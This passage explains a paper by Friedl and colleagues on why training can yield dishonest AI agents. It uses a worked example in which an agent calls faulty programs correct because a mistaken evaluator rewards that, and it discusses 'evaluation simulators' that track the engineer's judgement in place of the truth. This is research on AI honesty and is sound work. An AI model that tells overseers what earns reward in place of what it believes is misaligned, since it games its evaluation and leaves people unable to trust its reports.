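A companion theorem does need interventions. Under this theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of programs are faulty, and all the correct programs and 60 per cent of the faulty ones pass a set of tests. The engineer approves whatever passes. Of every 100 programs, 68 pass and 48 of those are faulty, so a program that passes is probably faulty. But the agent must call it correct to earn the most reward.

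But this answer is dishonest only if the agent knows it is false. An agent that wrongly believed that faulty programs always fail the tests would give the same answers and earn the same reward, and it would be honest. To exclude this case, Friedl and colleagues rely on the robust-agents theorem, which requires good performance under interventions. Suppose someone makes every program faulty and hides the test results from the agent. The mistaken agent would expect the engineer to reject every program, but 60 per cent would pass. An agent that must also perform well in this situation can't hold the mistaken belief. If good performance were required only on the original distribution, the companion theorem would be false.

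Together the theorems show that developers cannot prevent dishonesty just by adding programs with subtle flaws to the training data, because the engineer's judgement must also improve. If the engineer still misjudges these programs in ways the agent can predict, adding them turns a strategy that might produce a dishonest agent into one where every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

### How much the impossibility theorem rules out

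The theorem proves less than its title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which amounts to saying that nothing in the training strategy favours honest agents over simulators that behave identically in training. Real training methods may favour some agents over others, for example because they are simpler. The argument isn't specific to honesty, since Friedl and colleagues first prove it as a general lemma about any two goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere.

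The paper presents the result as a guide for solutions, which need some way to distinguish agents that can't be told apart by their behaviour in training. It suggests, among other things, giving feedback based on the agent's internal workings. The theorem doesn't apply to a strategy that reliably detects whether an agent is computing its own best guess or the engineer's.

Such a strategy would still have to identify the agent's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model.
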